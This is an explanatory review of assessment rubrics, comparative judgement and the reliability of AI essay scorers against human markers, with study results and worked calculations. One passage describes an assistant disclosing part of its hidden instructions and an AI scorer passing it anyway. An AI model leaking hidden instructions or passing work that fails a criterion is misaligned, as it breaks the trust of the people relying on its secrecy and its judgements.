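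A school can want its teachers to apply the same standard without wanting thirty identical essays. A rubric row that requires a thesis in the first paragraph makes both the marking and the essays uniform, while a row that asks for a convincing case can leave the form open. Kohn would not accept this solution because he opposes grades altogether. He cites research in which students who paid too much attention to how well they were doing thought more superficially and lost interest, but he concedes that rubrics are not the only cause. His objection applies to almost any assessment that keeps students focused on how they are doing.

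In *Against rubrics*, Bechter and Swierczek (2024) draw on the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who denied that science has one fixed method. They accept that rubrics are useful but argue that these constrain assessment unnecessarily. They want a more flexible approach that takes account of context and prioritises creativity and individual differences. The comparison with science is limited because later results may convince everyone else that a scientist was right to break the rules, whereas a marker who ignores the rubric seldom gets such a check, and the student suffers if the marker is wrong.

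### How far the reply succeeds

Panadero and Jonsson are right that the critics have not shown that rubrics cause narrowing in general. They also found that many critics assume rubrics are used only for exams and other final grades. Students have little incentive to game a rubric when the teacher hands it out with a first draft, invites questions and gives no mark.

The rubric also contributes to the narrowing, even when high stakes give students the reason to work towards its criteria, because a published rubric lets them see exactly what those criteria are. An exam board can't make its exams unimportant, so it has to choose criteria that do little damage when thousands of students and teachers work towards them.

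Whether the lack of evidence of harm is reassuring also depends on what researchers measured. Suppose a study gives half the classes the street rubric and scores all the essays on its three rows. If the rubric makes the essays less funny or less original, the scores will not show it, because no row covers those qualities. Many such studies could find no narrowing even if it were common. Evidence of safety would have to come from studies that use a measure able to detect the harm.

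*What do we know about rubrics used in higher education?*, a review of research on universities, found that recommendations for using rubrics properly also rest on anecdotal evidence. Panadero and Jonsson themselves want researchers to test rubrics' possible limitations instead of dismissing them.

### What rubrics do for learning

Researchers have tested the benefits of rubrics more directly. *Effects of Rubrics on Academic Performance, Self-Regulated Learning, and self-Efficacy* (Panadero, Jonsson and colleagues, 2023) combined the results of experiments and similar studies with control groups. It measured effects in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.5 means that the average student with a rubric scored half a standard deviation above the average student without one.

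| Outcome | Studies | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic performance | 21 | 0.57 | 0.31 to 0.83 |
| Improvement in performance since a first test | 12 | 0.38 | 0.02 to 0.75 |
| Self-regulated learning (planning and checking one's own work) | 5 | 0.23 | −0.15 to 0.60 |
| Self-efficacy (confidence in being able to do the task) | 4 | 0.18 | 0.07 to 0.29 |

The first figure may be too high, because small studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published. Allowing for moderate bias lowers it to 0.45, and severe bias to 0.33. At 0.45, the average student with a rubric would do better than about 67% of students without one, a substantial benefit for an inexpensive tool.

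Effects on performance vary widely between studies. Panadero and colleagues would expect a new study's effect to fall between −0.56 and 1.70. If effects are normally distributed around the uncorrected average, about 15% of similar studies would have a true effect below zero. Neither the number of criteria nor the number of levels explained the variation.

In *Using rubrics for formative purposes* (to improve work, not just to grade it), Jonsson, Panadero and colleagues (2025) looked for an explanation in the 15 studies that scored highest for research quality. They called an intervention successful if its effects were above the median of 0.41. Seven were successful, six less successful and two mixed.

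In the successful studies, someone usually explained what the rubric meant and how to use it. Students then wrote a draft, received feedback or assessed it themselves, and revised it. In one study, primary pupils underlined a phrase from the rubric, such as "clearly states an opinion", in coloured pencil and then marked where their draft did this. If they couldn't find a place, they wrote themselves a reminder for the final version. The effects ranged from 0.66 to 0.99. In a much less successful study, the teachers only posted the rubric in an online discussion forum.

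All seven successful interventions included self-assessment. Three of the 15 studies had neither self- nor peer assessment, and none of those three was fully successful. The rubrics may therefore explain only part of the interventions' success, since students who check and revise their drafts would probably also improve with guidance less formal than a rubric.

Even with explanations, feedback and revision, three of the less successful studies had effects from −0.05 to −0.25. Jonsson and colleagues suggest that one rubric was too difficult for primary pupils and that the other two left out subject knowledge. For example, nine- and ten-year-olds in one study had to say whether sugar dissolves faster as cubes or as loose crystals. The rubric's criteria were science words, details, completeness and an answer that made sense. A child could follow all of these without knowing anything about dissolving.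 With so few studies, it is easy to find a plausible reason for each failure afterwards, so Jonsson and colleagues are right to treat their findings as hypotheses.

These results make it hard to argue that rubrics generally damage students' work, but they don't settle the dispute with Torrance. The child with the coloured pencil may be learning to argue or to satisfy a checklist, and either could raise the score on the same criteria. A better experiment would give the rubric to a randomly chosen half of the classes, set every class a different task without it months later, and ask judges who had never seen the criteria which pieces were better. Panadero and colleagues also call for research on long-term effects and on whether students apply what they have learned in other subjects.

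### Comparative judgement

Judges without criteria are the basis of *comparative judgement*, the main alternative to rubrics and the method that Humphry and Heldsinger used to check their redesigned one. The judges choose the better response in one pair after another, and a statistical model turns their choices into a scale. The psychologist Louis Thurstone laid the groundwork in 1927. In a common version of the model,

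log-odds that A beats B = quality of A − quality of B

The formula resembles the Rasch model's but has no term for severity, because a harsh judge is harsh to both essays. Judges also don't have to decide what a score of 4 looks like. According to the Chartered College of Teaching, the education writer Daisy Christodoulou considers absolute judgements with rubrics unreliable, and comparison avoids them.

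Comparative judgement can be very reliable. In Western Australia, the scale built from the judges' choices correlated at 0.921 with the rubric totals. If the errors in the two measures were independent, their correlation could be no higher than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. The comparative scale would then have a reliability of at least 0.921², or about 0.85, even if the rubric totals contained no error. Reliability would probably be lower within a single class, where ability varies less.

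High reliability takes many comparisons. If p is the probability that one essay beats another, each comparison adds p(1 − p) to the information about it, which is 0.25 for an even match and almost nothing for a hopeless one. After n comparisons, the error variance of an essay's position is roughly

error variance = 1 ÷ (n × average of p(1 − p))

Suppose the quality of 100 essays has a standard deviation of 1.5 units and the pairs are random. The average of p(1 − p) is then about 0.146. If a comparison takes three minutes, the costs look like this:

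| Comparisons per essay | Approximate reliability | Comparisons in total | Hours of judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.62 | 250 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 500 | 25 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 40 | 0.93 | 2,000 | 100 |

The reliabilities are slightly too high because the calculation treats the quality of the essay each one is compared with as known. By comparison, two markers who each spent five minutes on every essay would need about 17 hours in total. Software can save time by pairing essays that seem close in quality, but its early estimates depend partly on luck, and using them to pair essays can make the scale look more reliable than it is.

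Comparative judgement answers Sadler's objections better than any rubric, because judges can respond to humour, unusual combinations of qualities and things they can't name. But they may respond to the wrong things. Judges who all preferred elegance to evidence, like Rezaei and Lovorn's education students, would still produce a highly reliable scale.

The method also gives each essay a position on a scale without explaining it. Amira would learn that her essay came 31st out of 100, but not that it lacked evidence. To set a pass mark, the school would have to include essays it had already graded, or have experts choose a point on the scale. Kohn would probably like the method even less than rubrics, because ranking children against one another is one of the uses of assessment he most wants to abandon.

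Teachers can combine comparative judgement with rubrics. The Chartered College of Teaching describes a "backwards rubric", for which teachers use comparative judgement to find the best work and then write criteria based on what they see in it. If an unusual piece, such as a shopkeeper's diary, ranked near the top, teachers might add humour or originality to the new rubric. The next class would still receive a fixed list of criteria, though, and some students would no doubt imitate the diary to meet them.

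## How consistent AI scorers are, and how closely they match human markers

Comparative judgement can take days of people's time. A language model can apply a rubric to 100 essays in minutes, so schools and AI developers have good reason to want one that works. Calling an AI scorer "reliable" can mean that one model gives a response the same score twice, that different models give it the same score, or that a model gives the score a human marker would. Recent models usually score consistently and agree with each other fairly well, but their agreement with human markers ranges from good to very poor.

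### Whether a model repeats its own score

*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence. In March 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash gave marks out of 100 to 761 psychology assignments by students at Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham universities. Each model marked 165 of the assignments five times to test stability. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single mark ranged from 0.968 to 0.999 across the models.

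British universities group marks into classes, such as a First for 70 and above and an upper second for the 60s. The class stayed the same across runs for 99% of assignments with the most consistent model and 87% with the least consistent. So even with an ICC near 1, a noticeable minority of students, mostly those near a boundary, can get a class that depends on the run.

These runs used a temperature of 0. Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, and 0 removes nearly all of it. The setting may matter less than expected. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026) varied it from 0.3 to 1.0 while GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored physics answers, and found relatively little effect on the model's agreement with instructors.

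*Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues, 2025) reports a much less favourable result. Five models (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Small 3.1 and DeepSeek Prover v2) each scored 67 Italian master's students' projects three times. Gaggioli and colleagues measured stability with Kendall's W, which is 1 when every run ranks the projects in the same order. The median was below 0.30. Three random orderings would give about 0.33, so the runs ranked the projects no more alike than chance.

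The same paper also describes the models as highly consistent, and both descriptions can be true. Claude's totals averaged 29.1 out of 30, with a standard deviation of only 0.6. When nearly every project gets 29 or 30, scores hardly change from one run to the next, but tiny changes can reorder the projects. Tied scores also lower W unless the calculation corrects for them, so the figure may be too low.

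Evidence that a model scores consistently also applies only to the version tested. Tang and colleagues cite research by Bui and Barrot in which ChatGPT did not give similar scores to the same essays at two different times. A school that checks its AI scorer in September may be using a different version by June. Consistent scores can also be wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study of two small models whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of a human panel.

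### Whether different models agree

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) compared AI models with human markers. Thirty American university students of Mandarin each wrote two stories based on pictures and two replies to emails, using tasks from AP Chinese, an exam that school students take for university credit. Two of the exam's markers scored all 120 pieces from 0 to 6, and so did GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models also received sample responses with scores.

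| What the coefficient describes | Human markers | AI scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Two markers' scores for the same story | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Two markers' scores for the same email | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| One score for one story, as a guide to story writing in general | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| One score for one email, as a guide to email writing in general | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Average of two markers on two stories and two emails | 0.81 | 0.71 |

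The human markers differed more than the models in how harsh they were overall. The models disagreed more about how to rank the students, which makes scores less reliable for ranking.

The human column depends on two people, and the AI column averages over models of very different quality. A weak model such as GPT-3.5, which began scoring in October 2023, lowers the panel's average agreement. A panel of newer models would probably agree more closely. The AI figures measure agreement among models, so they would be just as high if all seven shared a mistaken idea of good Chinese.

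Song, Lee and Jiao also tested panels that combined human and AI markers. One person and two models gave more reliable scores than three models. For the emails, though, adding a second model to a panel of one person and one model made the scores less reliable. A simple average gave the two models two-thirds of the weight, although the human was the more consistent marker. Giving the human more weight could have prevented this drop in reliability.

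Newer models agree with each other more closely. The three that Corsi and colleagues tested had an ICC of 0.91 for the average of their marks, which corresponds to about 0.77 for a single model's mark.

Models can also rank answers in much the same order but pass different proportions of them. Zhao and Li had GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen score 996 short science answers, and the scores from each pair of models correlated at about 0.90. With the same pass mark for all three, GPT passed 69% of the answers officially labelled correct, DeepSeek passed 71% and Qianwen passed 50%.

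Agreement also depends on the criterion. In the Italian study, the models agreed moderately with the instructors about coherence and originality but hardly at all about pertinence and feasibility. Pertinence meant that a project addressed the course's theme of well-being and defined a suitable new skill. The instructors had taught the course, while the models had only a short description of the criterion. That may well explain the low agreement, but the high scores may also explain it, because they left little variation to agree on.

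### How closely AI scorers match human markers on essays

*LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 4. It used two tasks from ASAP, a public collection of American school essays, and 1,917 essays from DREsS, a collection by university students learning English. On each ASAP task, agreement between two human markers was 0.72, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). No model scored above 0.30 with either marker, and the best model result on DREsS was 0.34.

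Correlations were higher, up to 0.57 on ASAP, so the low QWK comes partly from differences in severity and spread. But the errors were also large. On the task scored from 1 to 6, Llama 3, the model that correlated best with human scores, differed from them by about 1.25 points on average, while the two human markers differed from each other by about 0.35.

Newer models were not consistently better. On that task, QWK was about 0.30 for Llama 3 and 0.15 for Llama 4, but Llama 4 did best on DREsS. GPT-5 mini had smaller errors than GPT-4.1 on ASAP and larger ones on DREsS. This is weak evidence about the strongest models, because GPT-5 mini and the version of Llama 4 tested are small for their generation.

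A second comparison found much better agreement on holistic scores. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested three sizes of Llama 3.1, from 2024, and two sizes of GPT-OSS, from 2025. The middle-sized Llama, with 70 billion parameters, did best on all three collections:

| Collection | Essays | Type of scoring | Best QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
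| ASAP 2.0 | 24,728 | One holistic score | 0.60 |
| DREsS | 8,487 | Three criteria | 0.41 |
| ELLIPSE | 6,482 | Six criteria | 0.32 |

Kucia and colleagues conclude that good agreement on holistic scores doesn't carry over to analytic ones. That is probably right, but the rows differ in their essays as well as in the type of scoring. Human scores also vary less on ELLIPSE, which by itself lowers QWK. A cleaner test would have the same people score the same essays both holistically and analytically.

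Agreement with human markers was 0.60 here but 0.30 in Mathew's study, even though the Llama models were closely related. The essays, prompts and settings all differed, so a model's agreement with human markers can't be treated as a fixed property of the model.

Corsi and colleagues found the same thing with models from late 2025 and 2026. They set aside 153 assignments to choose a prompt for each model, then compared the models' marks with the official ones on the other 608:

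| University | Assignments | QWK, by model | Average error, in marks | Same class as the human mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 106 | 0.48 to 0.61 | 5.0 to 6.3 | 55 to 62% |
| Nottingham | 138 | 0.35 to 0.41 | 5.1 to 5.9 | 48 to 57% |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 364 | 0.28 to 0.33 | 8.3 to 8.6 | 34 to 37% |

*AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026), the University of Cambridge's announcement of the research, reported that the models matched the human degree class about half the time. Over all 608 assignments, the figures in the table give a match rate of 42% to 44%, depending on the model. A scorer that gave every assignment an upper second would have matched the human class 53% of the time at Cambridge and 36% at Manchester Metropolitan. The models did slightly better than that at Cambridge and no better at Manchester Metropolitan.

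Poor human marking could explain some of this. Each assignment had only one official mark, so Corsi and colleagues could not measure how well human markers agreed. They instead cite published correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between university markers. The best model's rank correlation at Manchester Metropolitan was 0.43, which would be the limit for a perfect scorer only if the human marks had a reliability of about 0.19 (0.43²), and that is implausibly low. The best at Cambridge was 0.67, which would be the limit if the reliability were 0.45, near the bottom of the published range. So GPT-5.4 might be close to the limit at Cambridge, but no model can have been close to it at Manchester Metropolitan.

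These results also only partly test rubric scoring. The prompts that gave Claude and Gemini the smallest errors contained no rubric, and the best prompt for GPT-5.4 contained only short grade boundaries and the names of the criteria. The universities' full rubrics made Gemini less accurate and did not help Claude or GPT-5.4.

### Studies that found agreement close to the human level

Estonia plans to move its school-leaving exams onto computers. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT and Gemini models on essays from a national trial with 781 students in year 9 and 764 in year 12. Two people scored each essay from 0 to 3 on nine criteria, for a maximum of 27. The models received the official rubric but no scored examples. Karjus and colleagues report that automated scores can be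 about as good as human ones and tend to fall within the range of the human scores.

That range is sometimes easy to hit. One essay got 19 points from one person and 0 from the other, so almost any cautious score would have fallen between them. Still, the human marking that an AI scorer would assist also has faults. In the real year 12 exam in 2024, 8.5% of 7,672 essays needed a third marker because the first two differed by more than 30%. That year 96 students appealed, and 60% of them got a higher score.

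In the physics study, Tang and colleagues had four instructors and GPT-4o score 20 handwritten answers to a problem about a stone thrown from a library roof. GPT-4o agreed with the instructors on total scores about as well as they agreed with each other. Agreement was best on very good and very bad answers and worst on middling ones with partly correct reasoning, where a school most needs a second opinion. It was also better for clearly defined concepts than for long procedures. The researchers chose the 20 answers to include strong, middling and weak work, and such a wide mix raises the ICC.

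*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, compared five ways of using AI to score school essays, biology answers, attempts by AI systems to order DNA, and chatbots' replies to harmful requests. The models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the mini version of each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all from 2024 or 2025. The simplest method, a single request containing the whole rubric, worked best. It reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points of the scale compared with baseline AI scorers. Having a model break the rubric into weighted sub-criteria did worse.

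The best version also matched or beat human non-experts at less than a thousandth of the cost. But the baselines were weak. Most were small models that other researchers had trained for scoring. The non-experts were three administrative assistants who scored 47 essays and three research assistants who scored 48 biology answers. Matching them is useful if the alternative is hiring similar people, but it doesn't show that a model can replace an expert.

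How a model is prompted and supervised can matter as much as the model itself. In *LLM Raters of Writing and Reasoning*, a conference paper from April 2026, GPT-4o scored school students' written evaluations of scientific evidence. With a rubric, scored examples and human oversight, its agreement with human markers (kappa) was 0.73 to 0.75. When the researchers removed both the context in the prompts and the oversight, kappa fell to −0.05, which is no better than chance. Because they removed both at once, it isn't clear how much of the earlier agreement was due to the model and how much to the people supervising it.

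### Severity, criterion by criterion

In Kucia's study, AI marking was harshest for grammar and for conventions such as spelling and punctuation. On ELLIPSE's scale from 1 to 5, the best model scored both about one point below the human markers on average. For grammar, the average shortfall was 1.04 points and the average error, ignoring direction, was 1.06, so nearly all the model's errors were scores that were lower than the human ones.

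QWK was 0.20 for grammar and 0.57 for cohesion, which looks as if the model could judge one and not the other. But QWK penalises severity as well as poor ranking, and the published means and spreads make it possible to separate them:

QWK = 2 × covariance ÷ (variance of human scores + variance of AI scores + squared difference in means)

For grammar, the three terms in the denominator are about 0.48, 0.29 and 1.08. The last comes from the difference in means and makes up more than half the total. The correlation between the model's grammar scores and the human ones, calculated from these terms and the QWK, is about 0.50, not far below the 0.59 for cohesion. Adding one point to each of the model's grammar scores would raise QWK from 0.20 to about 0.49.

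This may also reconcile the result with *AI as Essay Grader*, from the Technical University of Munich (TUM). It summarises a study in which 37 German teachers and several models, up to OpenAI's o1, scored 20 school essays. TUM calls AI helpful with spelling and risky with content. A model can notice spelling errors well and still take off too many points for them.

The error may not have been the model's. All the ELLIPSE writers were learning English, and human markers often make allowances for that. Kucia and colleagues told the models nothing about the writers, and they suggest that the models may have applied the standard of an ideal native speaker. Whether allowances belong in the score depends on what the score is meant to measure. Mathew and colleagues saw a similar difference in essays that human markers gave full marks. All of these essays contained minor language errors, for which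 the models often took off points. At the low end of the scale, the models gave higher scores than people did to short essays that addressed the question but had little development.

Length itself influenced scores less than many people suspect. On ASAP 2.0, word count had a correlation of 0.71 with human scores and 0.47 with the best model's scores. On ELLIPSE, the correlation was higher for the model (0.33) than for people (0.18).

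AI scorers can be harsher or more lenient than human markers overall. The three models in Corsi's study gave lower marks than people on average at every university. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) reports on a study by Cardiff and Melbourne universities of 50 undergraduate bioscience essays, in which two versions of ChatGPT typically gave higher marks than people. A correction that works in one setting could therefore widen the gap with human markers in another.

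To correct for an AI scorer's severity, a school needs some essays with human scores. Kucia and colleagues found that five were often enough to detect a bias on ELLIPSE, but on ASAP 2.0 one combination of model and prompt needed 1,460 because its bias was so small. Measuring a bias well enough to correct it takes more essays than detecting it. Corsi and colleagues used 153 assignments to calculate a correction of 3.9 marks. Adding this to each of Claude's marks reduced its average error from 7.4 marks to 6.7.

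### Too few very high and very low marks

Mathew, Kucia and Corsi all found that AI scorers avoid the ends of the scale. This is their other main fault, and correcting for severity doesn't fix it. In Corsi's study, the models gave an average of 11.6 marks more than people did to work that people had marked below 50, and 11.9 fewer to work that people had given a First. When the human marks for two assignments differed by 10, the models' marks differed by only 2.5 to 3.

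Some of this compression would occur even with a perfect scorer. The assignments with the lowest human marks include some that the marker judged too harshly, and a perfect scorer would mark those higher. If the human marks had a reliability of 0.6, a 10-mark gap between them would shrink to 6 marks on average, and the perfect scorer's marks would have 77% of the spread of the human ones. The models' marks had between 46% and 83% of the human spread, depending on the model and university. Most of the compression is therefore real, but human error makes it look larger.

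Stretching the marks to restore the human spread raises QWK, but it can also increase the average error because it enlarges mistakes along with real differences. For Claude, QWK rose from 0.46 with the correction for severity alone to 0.49 with stretching, while the average error rose from 6.7 marks to 7.6. A university that reported only QWK would see an improvement and miss the increase in error.

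### Why agreement among models is not agreement with people

Corsi and colleagues found that averaging the scores of three models was no more accurate than using the best model at each university, although averaging avoided the need to know in advance which model that was. Independent errors tend to cancel out when scores are averaged, but all three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. Manchester Metropolitan had the closest agreement between models and the weakest agreement between models and human markers.

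The 63% is weaker evidence than it seems. If a human marker gives a good essay too low a mark, three accurate models will all appear to have marked it too high. Corsi and colleagues adjusted for the human mark, but with only one mark per assignment, no adjustment can separate the models' shared mistakes from the human marker's.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, avoided this problem by using data with three human markers per response. The responses were 1,182 AI answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The AI scorers were GPT-4, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3, a mixture of older and more recent models. The first three columns of figures are average correlations between two individual markers:

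| Criterion | Two people | Two AI scorers | One person and one AI scorer | Last figure corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Hallucinations (invented content) | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

If people and AI scorers judged the same quality and made independent mistakes, the correlation between a person and an AI scorer would be the square root of the product of the first two figures. For linguistic acceptability, that would be 0.36, but the actual correlation is 0.21. Dividing 0.21 by 0.36 gives 0.58, a rough estimate of how closely the AI scorers' shared view matches the people's shared view. The match is much better for task quality, which asks whether the answer meets requirements that anyone can check.

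Adding more AI scorers would only measure more precisely what they agree on. Further training on human judgements helped only a little, raising three models' average correlation with human scores from 0.08 to 0.13 on a separate set of answers to health questions. However, the data don't show that the human scores were right. Two people agreed only weakly about linguistic acceptability, and they may share prejudices of their own.

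AI scorers may all favour polished writing. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had three models from 2025 (Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) score 32 language models' answers to 100 writing tasks. One answer was an investor pitch for a company offering paid tutoring to school pupils in China, which had banned that kind of business in 2021. Claude gave it 9.3 out of 10 and Gemini 9.9, praising its professional presentation. When each model had to write down background knowledge on the subject and then draw up its own rubric before scoring, Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, while Gemini still gave 9.9.

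Across the answers of two of the 32 models, this procedure lowered the average correlation between scorers from 0.70 to 0.52 at a temperature of 0. Song, Zheng and Xu infer that much of the original agreement was about surface features. This is only partly sound, because the scorers were now using different rubrics, which lowers agreement regardless of what markers know. In a further test, just giving them the same five headings restored 62% of the agreement. The study also has no human scores of its own to check whether the new scores were better. Corsi and colleagues offer some support for the inference. The models' averaged marks correlated with 20 of 33 measures of length and language, while human marks correlated with only five. But averaging makes correlations easier to detect, and at Nottingham the models' correlations were mostly no stronger than the human ones.

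Song, Zheng and Xu also found that the three scorers ranked the 32 models in almost exactly the same order, with rank correlations of about 0.99, but their scores for individual answers correlated at only 0.72. The rankings agreed more closely because averaging over 100 tasks removes most of the noise, and because the models differed widely in quality, with average scores from 1.2 to 7.8. A developer choosing between two very different models can therefore rely on these averages far more than a student can rely on one score.

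Higher agreement among models is a poor goal in itself. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying the rubrics made AI scorers agree more with each other but no more with people.

Even a direct comparison with people can flatter an AI scorer. Researchers often compare it with the average of several human markers but compare the markers with one another individually. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), a paper on AI scoring of programming tasks, warns that combining human scores in this way often makes AI scorers appear to match or surpass people when the people disagree. The size of the advantage is easy to calculate. If an AI scorer correlates at c with one marker, and markers correlate at r with each other, its correlation with the average of k markers is

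c × √(k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r))

For task quality in Mukherjee's data, c is 0.418, r is 0.474 and k is 3, which gives 0.519. The AI scorers would appear to agree with people better than people agree with each other, even though the AI scores have not changed. To make the comparison fair, Mukherjee and colleagues left out one human marker at a time and compared both that person and the AI scorers with the average of the other two. The typical AI scorer then did worse than the person on all three criteria, and the best AI scorer did better only on task quality.

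## Whether AI scorers apply the criterion they are given

An AI scorer can give the same total as a human marker without judging each criterion as the rubric asks. Amira's street essay earns 3 points for argument, 1 for evidence and 3 for organisation. If an AI scorer gives her 2, 2 and 3, the total is still 7, and a comparison of totals would count this as perfect agreement. But the scorer has credited her with evidence she never offered and overlooked her answer to the objection.

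Averages over many responses hide even more. Suppose a scorer gets a random fifth of its yes-or-no verdicts wrong. A system whose answers really meet a share m of the criteria will appear to meet

0.8m + 0.2(1 − m) = 0.2 + 0.6m

of them. A system that meets 70% of the criteria gets 62%, and one that meets 60% gets 56%. The better system still comes out ahead, so a league table can be right even though one verdict in five is wrong.

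In *LEXRUBRIC*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found something similar with answers to Chinese legal questions. Three legal experts and an AI scorer, Qwen3.6-27B, applied the same criteria to six models' answers to 50 questions. The AI scorer agreed with an expert on 79.4% of the criteria on average, with a kappa of 0.589, but it put 90% of the pairs of models in the same order as the experts. A single wrong verdict barely changes a model's average, which rests on roughly 950 verdicts (about 19 criteria per question), but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether one answer overlooked a filing deadline.

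### Agreement on single criteria

Comparing verdicts criterion by criterion is a stricter test. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this, RuVerBench, in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* An earlier benchmark, RubricEval, covers short chat replies and, according to Peng and colleagues, has only limited human labels. Each of RuVerBench's 2,458 items consists of an AI system's output, one yes-or-no criterion and a human label. The outputs are research reports of about 7,100 tokens (words or parts of words) and records of coding sessions of about 49,400 tokens. Two groups of people independently labelled every item and agreed on 90.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.81. The researchers settled the disagreements by going back to the evidence.

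The figures below are *balanced accuracy*, the average of a scorer's accuracy on criteria the output meets and its accuracy on criteria the output fails. A scorer that always answers "met" gets 50%.

| Scorer | Research reports | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
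| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best models apply clear criteria about as well as trained people do. The comparison slightly favours the people, because the final labels were developed from their own verdicts. However, Peng and colleagues had removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to check, so the results apply to well-written criteria.

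A scorer with 94.7% accuracy still gets about one verdict wrong, on average, in a list of 20 criteria. If its mistakes are independent, it gets every verdict right on only a third of such lists. At 89.4% accuracy, that share falls to about a tenth. Having the same model vote three to five times helps a little, especially on coding sessions, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

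Accuracy also depends on the type of criterion. On the research reports, GPT-5.4 was 95.1% accurate on format criteria and 86.4% on logic criteria. Essay scoring shows similar differences. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), a study of graduate students writing in English as a second language, models' scores for the use of connectors consistently differed from human scores by more than a point.

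Peng and colleagues examined the strongest models' mistakes and found that scorers often accepted partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion. If a criterion required a response to explain deliveries, such a scorer would give full points to one that only said deliveries would need some thought. Scorers also added requirements that were not in the criterion, such as particular wording.

An AI scorer may judge something close to the criterion instead of the criterion itself, as in this example condensed from a real case. The criterion is whether an assistant keeps its hidden instructions out of its messages. A user asks for a secret key, and the assistant refuses, explaining that a rule in the workspace forbids sharing it. That rule was part of the hidden instructions, so the response fails. The scorer passes it anyway, reasoning that the assistant revealed no secrets.

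In *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) also found that an AI scorer gave too much credit for partial success. Their benchmark tests which values AI agents favour when two values conflict. Psychologists and the AI scorer both rated 100 records of agents' actions on 1,080 criteria in total, giving 0 for not met, 1 for partly met and 2 for clearly met. They agreed exactly on 91.8% of the criteria, close to the AI scorer's 94.8% exact agreement with itself over five runs. In the most common disagreement, the psychologists gave 1 and the AI scorer gave 2. The psychologists were instructed to choose the lower score when the evidence was ambiguous, which may explain part of the difference. On a yes-or-no list, an equally lenient scorer would give full points for a partly met criterion.

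A model's strictness can also depend on the task. In Peng's study, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict on coding sessions and too lenient on research reports, while Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to be lenient on both. Telling the scorer to require that criteria be fully met raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on a sample of the coding sessions by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

### Matching the label without reading the response

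A scorer can also reach the right verdict on a single criterion for an unrelated reason. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) included two baselines that did not use the text of the response. On HelpSteer2, a collection of rated replies from AI assistants, always giving the same verdict matched the human label 60.0% of the time, while three language models matched it between 39.2% and 54.6% of the time. On a collection of long answers to everyday questions, a baseline based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer was right 68.1% of the time, and none of the scorers differed significantly from it. On data like these, ordinary accuracy cannot show that a scorer used the response, let alone that it applied the criterion.

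The problem lies partly in the human labels. In HelpSteer2, people's scores for correctness correlated at 0.94 with their scores for overall helpfulness. An AI scorer that judged helpfulness instead of correctness would therefore still match the correctness labels very well.

The study mainly compared language models with *decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The decision models were TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. The language models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all from their makers' faster and cheaper ranges. Rao and Callison-Burch compared each decision model with each language model on nine datasets, giving 27 comparisons per decision model. Jev was significantly more accurate in four and less accurate in four, and the Decider was more accurate in eight and less accurate in five. When scoring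 one criterion at a time, the language models cost between 29 and 357 times as much as the decision models. Being able to reason in words before answering evidently gave the language models little advantage in matching human labels.

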